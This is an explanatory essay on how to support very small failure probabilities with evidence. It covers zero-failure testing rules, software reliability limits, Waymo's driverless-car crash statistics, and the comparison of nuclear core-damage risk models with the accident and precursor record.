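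Rae and colleagues tested the list against nine published peer reviews, covering subjects from reactor safety to gluten in food, and 76 of the 78 flaws appeared in at least one. This shows that the flaws are realistic. It is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because they added any error they found that was not already on the list, and a flaw that reviewers routinely overlook would still be missing. The levels are only a rough guide to severity. False independence is a Level Three flaw, where errors are supposed to be comparable to the underlying uncertainty, but the assessment with the twelve bolts was almost certainly wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude.

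Even if a reviewer finds none of the 78 flaws, the review does not show whether the system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

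## How much failure-free experience a small probability needs

To find out how often a system fails, an engineer has to run it and count the failures. A good system will usually have none, so the engineer needs to know how small a failure probability a failure-free record can support.

### Three divided by p

Let p be the probability that the system fails on a demand. If the demands are independent, the probability of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, a system that fails with probability p must have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing the clean record:

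(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, n has to be about 3/p for 95 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and n rises to about 4.6/p. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same multiples for the levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics. For software that runs continuously, hours replace demands.

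| Failure probability to support | Demands with no failure, 95% confidence | Demands with no failure, 99% confidence | Demands with one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million |
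| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

The model of the two-channel protection system gives a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, so the engineer needs about 30,000 failure-free demands to support that estimate. At ten real demands a year, that would take 3,000 years. If the engineer can simulate a realistic demand on a test rig in ten minutes, the tests would take about seven months.

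The system might well fail this test even if the model is right. A system that fails on exactly 1 demand in 10,000 will fail three times on average in 30,000 demands, and has only a 5 per cent chance of completing them without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, its failure probability would have to be about 58 times lower than the figure the engineer is trying to support. This is another reason to test for the probability that the decision requires. If the regulator requires only 1 in 1,000, the engineer needs 3,000 demands without a failure, and a system that fails on 1 in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance of passing.

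### When the system fails during the test

One failure does not end the test if the engineer allowed for it in the plan. The chance of at most one failure in n demands is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which falls to 0.05 when n is about 4.7/p. The engineer testing for 1 in 10,000 then needs 47,000 demands instead of 30,000. With two failures, it is 63,000. The engineer has to choose the number of permitted failures in advance. An engineer who plans for 30,000 clean demands, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 47,000 gives a system at the limit two chances to pass, and it will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

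When software fails, the engineer will usually want to repair the fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault may be. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the program for a long time without a failure. A cautious engineer therefore restarts the count of failure-free time from zero after a repair.

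Analysts can also use "reliability growth" models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers remove faults. These models work well for modest targets, but further testing and repair bring diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

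### Even odds after a clean run

Users of a system want to know the probability that it will keep working, which a confidence bound does not give. Littlewood and Strigini calculate it with a Bayesian analysis, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and updates those probabilities using the evidence.

Take a program that fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. It survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀). An observer who began with no knowledge of λ, and treated every rate as equally plausible, will now give each rate a weight of t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over those weights gives

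P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, provided it has not failed so far. Its chance of running for another 10,000 is about 9 per cent. To reach a median of a billion hours before the first failure, the observer needs to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

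No reasonable way of representing prior ignorance closes a gap of several orders of magnitude, though Littlewood and Strigini accept that the best way is open to argument. The Bayesian analysis also gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 3/t₀ for the failure rate, the same as the earlier rule. Only strong prior grounds for confidence would change the result much. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe in the million hours beforehand.

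### Why aviation asks for a billion hours

Aviation authorities require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation in civil airliners, which is reasonable for a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this gives about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The figure implies about 100 million flying hours in total, or nine hours a day for each aircraft. Each aircraft has many critical systems, and if it had 100 that only just met the target, the expected number of catastrophic failures across the fleet over the 30 years would be about ten.

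At the time, the requirement excluded software faults. The industry bodies that wrote the guidance on airborne software had concluded that no method of estimating the probability of software errors gave enough confidence, so they set out good practice and gave no number. Leaving software out of a risk analysis amounts to assuming that it never fails. Littlewood and Strigini objected that if the target came from a risk analysis of the aircraft, it had to cover failures from every cause, including design faults.

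### The same limit from the program's inputs

In the same year, two NASA engineers reached a similar conclusion by counting inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second. A ten-hour flight has 360,000 inputs, so the probability of a failure during the flight is

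1 − (1 − p)^360,000,

where p is now the probability of failure on one input. To keep the result down to one in a billion, p can be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program that good would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers who wanted to observe even one failure would therefore need over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

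They then examined ways around the problem, but reliability growth models did not help enough. They used test data on six real programs to project how many faults programmers would have to remove to reach the target. Even if the programs kept improving at the same pace, finding the last of those faults would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Testing faster than real time helps with systems that rarely receive inputs. If an input arrives once a day and testers can simulate it in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. A protection system that acts a few times a year benefits, but a flight-control program does not, because it uses most of its computer's capacity all the time. Testers also have to check whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

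Voting among separately written programs does not avoid the need for long testing either. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two or more would fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure is instead once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took that as proof of independence would underestimate the rate more than 300-fold. Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can refute independence when programs fail fairly often, but they cannot confirm it at the rates aviation requires, because joint failures must themselves be that rare, which makes their rate just as hard to measure.

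### Limits that move

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that their earlier paper set a lower limit on the failure probability that anyone can support, though other writers have often cited it for a limit of about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They call the idea that the same limit applies to every system "absurd". A nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control runs on a vast network of interacting programs. The failure probability that engineers can support depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing they can pay for.

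Cheap, fast computers had also moved the limits in the intervening 20 years by making very long simulated tests feasible. The protection system proposed for a new British reactor design, the UK EPR, was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in a billion, a limit 100 times stricter than the one for the earlier Sizewell B plant. Supporting that figure at 95 per cent confidence takes 3 billion demands without a failure. A bank of computers simulating 1,000 demands a second would finish in 35 days.

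Littlewood and Strigini warn that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment. This includes the harness, which feeds demands to the program, and the oracle, which is the means of deciding whether each response is right. If the engineer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the oracle and the program contain the same misunderstanding of the plant, 3 billion clean runs do not reduce that chance, because a shared misunderstanding would also produce clean runs. Beyond a certain point, money is better spent on checking the oracle than on further runs.

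### Does safety require ultra-reliable software?

*Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) begins by comparing the failure rate that testing can demonstrate with the actual accident record. If testing can show only that a critical system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, then 100 such systems on each airliner, over 50 million flying hours a year worldwide, could cause up to 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents from all causes was about 40, so avionics were clearly much safer than testing alone could show.

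Bishop argues that the test-based figure ignores two protections. Pilots and backup systems prevent most software failures from becoming accidents, and engineers correct faults once they appear. If the operator grounds the whole fleet after each dangerous failure until engineers have attempted a repair, then over the fleet's lifetime

expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix,

where N is the number of dangerous faults, p_acc is the chance that a failure leads to an accident, and p_fix is the chance that engineers diagnose and repair the fault after any one failure. The software's failure rate does not appear. A high rate only means that the failures, and the repairs, come sooner.

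In Bishop's example, the software has one dangerous fault, 1 failure in 1,000 causes an accident, and each attempted repair has a 10 per cent chance of success. The fleet would have about ten failures and 0.01 accidents in its lifetime. If the aircraft keep flying during a three-month repair, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. Bishop converts this to 1.3 accidents per billion hours over five years. The stated growth in sales implies half as many flying hours as Bishop used, so the figure should be about 2.6, which is still nearly 40 times lower than the rate without repairs.

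The low figure is an average over the fleet's lifetime, and Bishop acknowledges that early users might face a higher risk. The method also needs evidence for N, which no finite test provides directly. More importantly, engineers can learn from failures only if most of them are survivable. If every failure caused an accident, the same inputs would allow ten accidents instead of 0.01. Bishop's reply is good for airliners with backup controls and flight recorders, but it offers little reassurance about a hazard that would be disastrous the first time it occurred.

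### What driverless miles can settle

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to deaths involving driverless cars. American drivers then had a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have taken about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

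One company has now driven nearly that far. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. About 100 million of those came in the first half of 2026, judging by the total of 170.7 million at the end of 2025 that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites. Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages and differences imply these approximate counts:

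| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The first two rows contain plenty of events. The third has only three Waymo crashes, but that is enough to show a lower rate because the human figure is so much higher. If Waymo's true rate produced an average of nine such crashes over this distance, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only about 2 per cent, and nine would still be 84 per cent below the human figure.

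Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three fatalities over this distance, so even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of showing that it was no worse than human drivers. To show an 80 per cent reduction in deaths, like the reduction in injuries, Waymo would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a death. At the pace of early 2026, reaching that distance would take more than five more years.

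Less severe outcomes became measurable much earlier. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a comparison at 7.1 million miles that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, and another at 56.7 million that could divide crashes into eleven types. At Waymo's current benchmark, human drivers would have had only one or two serious-injury crashes in the first 7.1 million miles, so a count of zero would have been very weak evidence that Waymo was safer. The same applies to individual cities now. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over its 8.6 million miles there, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

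Other evidence supports the results for common crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury.

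One objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This answers the objection well for crashes in general, but it does not show how much of the 95 per cent reduction in serious injuries comes from empty seats.

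Waymo also pools the miles driven by every software version it has used. This gives a sound estimate of the fleet's record so far, but the latest version has driven only some of those miles, and a rare fault introduced by an update might not have appeared yet.

### Tests that do not match real use

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, in cities without appreciable snowfall. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. These limits don't weaken the result for those streets, but the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving on a mountain road in a blizzard.

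The same gap can invalidate a long test of the protection system. Suppose fires account for 1 in 100 real demands, and heat makes the system fail on 1 in 10 of those. Its true failure probability is then at least 1 in 1,000. If none of the 30,000 test demands simulates a fire, the system may pass them all, and the engineer will claim a failure probability ten times too low. Another 30,000 tests of the same kind would make the engineer more confident in the wrong figure.

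A test can also mislead when it includes every relevant condition but in the wrong proportions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86 per cent. The accuracy is 90.7 per cent when cats and dogs appear in the proportions found in Germany. Either tester could get that figure by reweighting the results to match those proportions, but reweighting cannot help with the untested fires because there are no results to reweight.

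Small mismatches can matter too. Ladkin describes software with a maintenance mode that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs and in which the software's critical function routinely fails. Records from earlier users would not normally cover that mode. If a new user's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there despite its long clean record. In another case, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

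Ladkin concludes that past operation is evidence of a small failure probability only if past and future inputs have the same distribution and someone detected every past failure. He considers this nearly impossible to establish for an operating system, even with 100 million hours of apparently failure-free logs, because the exact sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown almost never repeats. A protection system is easier to assess if it returns to the same initial state after each demand, because each demand is then a separate trial.

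### Disasters that leave no one to record them

A record can also be free of disasters because a disaster would have left nobody to read it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this bias in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), which considers disasters that could cause human extinction, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. People can observe only a history that allowed them to exist, so they tend to underestimate how often such disasters happen.

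Let P be the probability of the disaster over some long period and Q the probability that it would leave no observers. Among the histories that still have observers at the end, the share that include the disaster is

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

If P is 50 per cent and Q is 90 per cent, the share is about 9 per cent. Survivors who treated this share as the true probability would underestimate it more than fivefold. As Q approaches 1, the share approaches zero, whatever P is. The zero-failure rule becomes unreliable for the same reason. It relies on a dangerous system being unlikely to produce a clean record, but if every failure would eliminate the observers, anyone who can consult the record will find it clean.

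Philosophers disagree about how much survivors should discount their own survival as evidence of safety. In an example from John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed being shot, yet has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, people who live through a dangerous period have some evidence about how great the danger was. Survivorship bias is harder to dismiss for the distant past, when a disaster would have prevented the present observers from ever existing.

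A milder form of this selection bias affects ordinary safety records. A survey of the driverless fleets operating in 2026 would leave out Cruise, whose owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024 after one dragged a pedestrian in a 2023 crash. The remedy is to count every fleet that ever operated. For asteroid impacts, researchers can count craters on the Moon, because impacts there don't endanger the people who might later count them.

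## Comparing a risk model with a short accident record

A record without failures puts only an upper limit on a failure rate. But the world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and a few of their cores have melted, so a validator can compare the number of accidents with the number a model predicts. The result depends heavily on which accidents the validator counts and which reactors the model describes.

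### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400 after its report number. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, used event trees and fault trees to analyse two American plants. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), describes the study as the first comprehensive risk assessment of a nuclear power plant.

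The study also changed what engineers worried about. They had designed plants mainly to withstand the rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that smaller breaks, human error and common-cause failures could contribute more to the risk. Four years later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The study had identified this kind of accident as important, but that is not evidence for its figure of 1 in 20,000.

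By then, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis had criticized the figure. The group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The NRC then announced that it did not regard the study's numerical estimates of overall risk as reliable (Raju 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*).

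Understating the uncertainty also makes the risk look smaller. Analysts often describe an uncertain frequency with a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the middle of the curve is 1 in 20,000. If the analyst is 90 per cent sure that the true frequency lies within a factor of 3 of that value, the average is 1.25 times the middle value. With a factor of 10 the average is 2.7 times the middle value, and with a factor of 30 it is 8.5 times. The average rises with the uncertainty because a true frequency ten times the middle value adds nine expected accidents for every one estimated, while a true frequency one-tenth of the middle value removes only 0.9.

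Siu and colleagues found that in full assessments from the 1980s, the top of the stated range was usually at least about ten times the bottom. Even those ranges generally left out errors in the models' structure.

### Three accidents or eleven

If accidents are independent and happen at a frequency λ per reactor-year, the expected number in T reactor-years is m = λT, and the probability of exactly k is

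e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

At a predicted rate of 1 accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents in a record of 20,000 reactor-years is m = 1. The probability of three or more is then 1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + ½), or about 8 per cent, which is mildly surprising but no reason to reject the model. The probability of eleven or more is about 1 in 100 million.

Both results are based on a frequency of exactly 1 in 20,000. If the true frequency is instead uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, with the same error for every reactor, averaging the probabilities over the lognormal curve gives about a 27 per cent chance of three or more accidents and about a 5 per cent chance of eleven or more. Eleven accidents would therefore effectively rule out the exact estimate but only cast some doubt on the uncertain one. A modeller can make an estimate harder to refute by widening its range, but a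 regulator then learns less from it.

Published counts range from three to eleven. Siu and colleagues collected several published after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and others have appeared since. The table applies each count to 20,000 reactor-years. Its last column uses a frequency of 1 in 10,000, roughly the average from American plant assessments in the mid-1990s.

| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 | Chance at 1 in 10,000 |
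|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 3 |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 19 |
| Those five and Fermi 1 | 6 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 60 |
| Those five, two at Saint-Laurent and one at Greifswald | 8 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 900 |
| Those eight, Fermi 1, Chapelcross 2 and the Sodium Reactor Experiment | 11 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 120,000 |

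### Which accidents belong in the count

Some of the difference comes from experimental and prototype reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, where some fuel melted in 1966. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) leaves these reactors out because they were small. A validator who includes them must also count the trouble-free years of all similar reactors, and must be testing a model that covers such reactors, which WASH-1400 did not.

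Partial melts are harder to classify. At Saint-Laurent in France, 50 kilograms of the more than 100 tonnes of fuel in the core melted in 1969, and one of more than a thousand fuel channels melted in 1980. Raju reports a partial meltdown at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989, while Wheatley and colleagues say that 10 to 30 fuel elements overheated without melting. Wheatley and colleagues count only accidents in which about 1 per cent or more of the core melted, which leaves five core damage accidents.

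The right threshold for counting an accident is the one the model uses. Definitions of core damage vary between assessments, from a core that is about to overheat for lack of water to one that has melted through its vessel. WASH-1400 estimated the frequency of core melts, so an accident that melted a single fuel channel is not one of the events it predicted. Comparing a count based on the broadest definition with a prediction based on the narrowest guarantees a mismatch, even if the model is right.

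Raju counts the three reactors that melted at Fukushima Daiichi separately because each one adds its own reactor-years to the exposure. That is correct for estimating how often a reactor suffers core damage. But the formula above assumes independent accidents, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. If, as an extreme case, every accident destroyed exactly three reactors, then with one damaged core expected, the expected number of accidents would be one third, and the chance of at least one accident would be 28 per cent. The formula gives at least three damaged cores only an 8 per cent chance because it treats them as independent. A validator should therefore count three events when calculating the average frequency of core damage and one when judging how surprising the record is.

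WASH-1400's figure of 1 in 20,000 did not include earthquakes, other external events, or fires and floods inside the plant, according to Siu and colleagues. An accident caused by a tsunami therefore does not test the model. For the same reason, the figure was never the total chance of a melted core, although many readers took it that way.

WASH-1400 described American reactors, none of which had a design like Chernobyl's. The American record contains one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's estimated frequency of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents is 0.19, and the chance of at least one is 17 per cent. The record is consistent with that estimate, but also with many others. From the same record, Siu and colleagues calculate that the American frequency probably lies between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year,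 an eightyfold range.

### Raju's case against the industry's figures

Newer designs have much lower estimates than WASH-1400's. Raju examined three that manufacturers were offering to India or building there. The French company Areva put the core damage frequency of its EPR at 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, or about once in 1.4 million reactor-years. Westinghouse gave 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for its AP1000, and India's nuclear operator gave 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Raju compared these estimates with the record of eight accidents in the 15,247 reactor-years the world had accumulated by the end of 2012, or about one accident per 1,900 reactor-years.

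Raju began by treating all frequencies as equally plausible and updated on the record. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability that the true frequency is below some very low value λ₀ is approximately

(λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

For the EPR, λ₀T is 0.0108. With eight accidents, the result is 0.0108⁹/9!, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises it only to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Raju concludes that the historical data give "overwhelming evidence" against the whole method of probabilistic risk assessment.

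The arithmetic is right, but the manufacturers gave these figures for new designs, none of which had contributed to the accident record. The calculation rejects only the claim that the average reactor of the previous half-century was that safe, which nobody believed.

Raju anticipates part of this objection and repeats the analysis with an accident frequency that falls exponentially as the industry gains experience. (The calculation misdates two accidents slightly, but this barely affects the result.) The probability for the EPR rises to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 × 10⁻¹¹ with Fukushima counted once, which is still negligible. However, Raju assumes that safety has improved by at most a factor of 50. The EPR's figure is about 740 times lower than the average in the record, so this assumption nearly excludes it before any accident enters the calculation. A smooth decline also describes reactor improvement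 poorly. The reactors that melted down in 2011 had started up in the 1970s, and a new design can differ sharply from old plants that are still running.

Another part of Raju's analysis shows more clearly where the disagreement lies. To allow for a region with better safety, Raju stretches the rest of the world's experience in proportion: if the region is ten times safer, each reactor-year elsewhere counts as ten. The same rule can be applied to a new design with no experience of its own:

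| How much safer the EPR is than past reactors, by assumption | Probability that its frequency is as low as Areva says |
|---|---|
| No safer | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 10 times | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 100 times | 2 in a million |
| 1,000 times | 75 per cent |

The comparison depends almost entirely on whether the EPR is a hundred or a thousand times safer than its predecessors. Engineers would have to argue this from the design, because it can't be determined from accidents at the older reactors. Raju has still shown how large an improvement the manufacturers need to show, and it is harder to justify than a reader would guess from a table of core damage frequencies.

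### What a world average leaves out

After the Fukushima accident, critics complained that the NRC's models had failed to predict it and gave much lower accident frequencies than the worldwide record. George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, started the project that led to the report by Siu and colleagues.

Their main reply is that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all plants as "exchangeable", meaning that they have the same design and operating conditions throughout the record. One estimate after Fukushima, about 1 in 600, came from dividing the three melted reactors by 1,900 reactor-years for boiling-water reactors with similar containment buildings. Yet the assessments of American boiling-water reactors alone ranged from 4 to 80 in a million. Those plants differ in their cooling systems, their number of backup generators and the floods and earthquakes they face.

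Plants have also changed. Assessments from the mid-1990s implied about a 1 per cent chance per year of a core damage accident somewhere in a fleet of 100 American reactors. More recent ones, mostly from 2008 or later, implied about 0.5 per cent. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall partly to improvements at the plants and partly to better modelling, which lowered the estimates without making the plants safer.

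The objection is sound when someone uses the world average as an estimate for a particular plant. It doesn't protect the models as a group. If plant i has frequency λᵢ and runs for Tᵢ years, the expected number of accidents is

λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + λ₃T₃ + …

and this sum is correct however much the plants differ. Imagine 10,000 reactor-years at bad plants, with a true frequency of 1 in 1,000, and 10,000 at good plants, with 1 in 100,000. There will be about ten accidents on average, and the combined frequency will be about 1 in 2,000. That is fifty times too high for the good plants and half the correct figure for the bad ones. But if the modellers had given every plant 1 in 100,000, they would have predicted 0.2 accidents in total, and ten accidents would refute them without anyone assuming that the plants were alike. The count would not reveal which assessments were wrong.

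To do this test properly, a critic would need the assessment each plant had at the time, all with the same scope and definition of damage. Many plants had no assessment for much of the period covered by the record, so the critic has to guess what the models would have predicted. For the American fleet, a single accident is consistent with nearly any answer.

Siu and colleagues go further and say that risk assessments "do not make predictions". They compare an assessment to the odds for a pair of dice, where seven is the most likely total but the next roll may be something else. This explains why one surprising accident need not mean that a model is wrong. But a long run of twelves would be evidence that the stated odds were wrong, and a whole fleet's accident record can test a predicted frequency in the same way. Siu and colleagues partly accept this when they say that a large gap between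 the models and the worldwide accident record should prompt modellers to re-examine their usual practices.

### Learning from accidents that stopped short

The tsunami that wrecked Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, about ten kilometres away. One of Daini's four external power lines survived, the operators kept control, and no core was damaged. In a count of accidents, that day at Daini adds nothing, just like an uneventful day. Precursor analysis is meant to recover this lost information by studying precursors, which are events that went part of the way to an accident and then stopped.

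The NRC set up its precursor programme in 1979, after the Lewis group had recommended that analysts examine such events with WASH-1400's methods. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant owners must report certain failures and shutdowns to the NRC, and reviewers discard about 85 per cent of the reports. For each remaining report, analysts adjust a computer model of the plant to match what happened, marking the equipment that failed as failed and leaving everything else at its normal probability. They then calculate the chance that the event would have ended in core damage.

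For a small example, take a plant that loses its connection to the electricity grid. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps. Each fails to start 1 time in 50, and if both fail, the operators have a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power before the core overheats. If both generators are available, the conditional probability of core damage is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 50,000.

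If one generator is in pieces for maintenance, it is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000.

Analysts use a different calculation for a hidden fault, because the event that would have exposed it never happened. Suppose one generator is broken for three months, and the plant doesn't lose grid power in that time. If this plant loses grid power once in 20 years on average, the chance of losing it during those months was about 1 in 80. The broken generator would have raised the probability of core damage after such a loss from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000, so it added about 1 in 80,000 to the plant's risk of core damage.

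The NRC calls an event a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, with a higher cut-off for some shutdowns. It calls a precursor "important" if the result is at least 1 in 10,000 and "significant" if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The worst precursor this century was at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, where inspectors found that the lid of the reactor vessel had corroded and that debris might also have blocked the emergency cooling. The NRC put the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

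To estimate a frequency for a fleet, the analyst adds up the conditional probabilities and divides by the exposure:

core damage frequency ≈ (sum of conditional probabilities) / (reactor-years).

Suppose that over 1,000 reactor-years a fleet has two precursors that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an accident, and seventy that each had a 1 in 100,000 chance. These probabilities sum to 0.0027, so the estimated accident frequency is 2.7 in a million per reactor-year. The method gives an estimate above zero even though the fleet had no accidents, but nearly three quarters of that estimate comes from the two most serious precursors, and by chance there might have been none of those or five.

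The actual American record is similarly lopsided. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024 and 74 for 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. Two of the 74, both losses of grid power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. The number of precursors showed no significant trend over the decade, though diesel generator failures in the latest three years equalled the highest three-year total on record.

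Trends among the worst precursors are easy to misread. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* reported one important precursor from 2003 to 2009 and seven from 2010 to 2012, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.004). Only two occurred in the following decade. Plants may have corrected something quickly, or the cluster may have been partly chance, but there are too few events to tell which.

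### What the precursors say about the models

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, used the same method to compare models with experience. They note that a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year would imply 0.15 core damage accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and an 86 per cent chance of none. Five occurred, three of them at Fukushima. Even if those three count as one, the probability of three or more accidents would have been only about 1 in 2,000, so the figure cannot be right for the whole history of nuclear power worldwide.

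For American reactors, however, their precursor estimate falls by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island, when the NRC required extensive changes to equipment and training. They conclude that the later record supports current American estimates of less than 1 in 10,000, and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 for plants with good safety systems and few external hazards.

They also compared regions. The figures below are core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, with the largest events shown separately:

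| Fleet | Reactor-years | From other precursors | Added by the largest events |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, full record | 4,300 | 2.5 | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States since 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 | none |
| Northern and Western Europe and Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | none |
| Japan, Korea and India | 2,800 | 1.4 | 12.1 (both Fukushima plants in 2011) |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 2,300 | 4.8 | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |

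Before 2011, the estimated risk for the Asian fleet would have been close to that for the European one. The precursors gave little warning of the tsunami, and the accident that followed raised the estimate almost tenfold in one day. For regions outside the United States, Wheatley and colleagues had to convert scores on the International Nuclear Event Scale into probabilities, and they describe the results as very imprecise.

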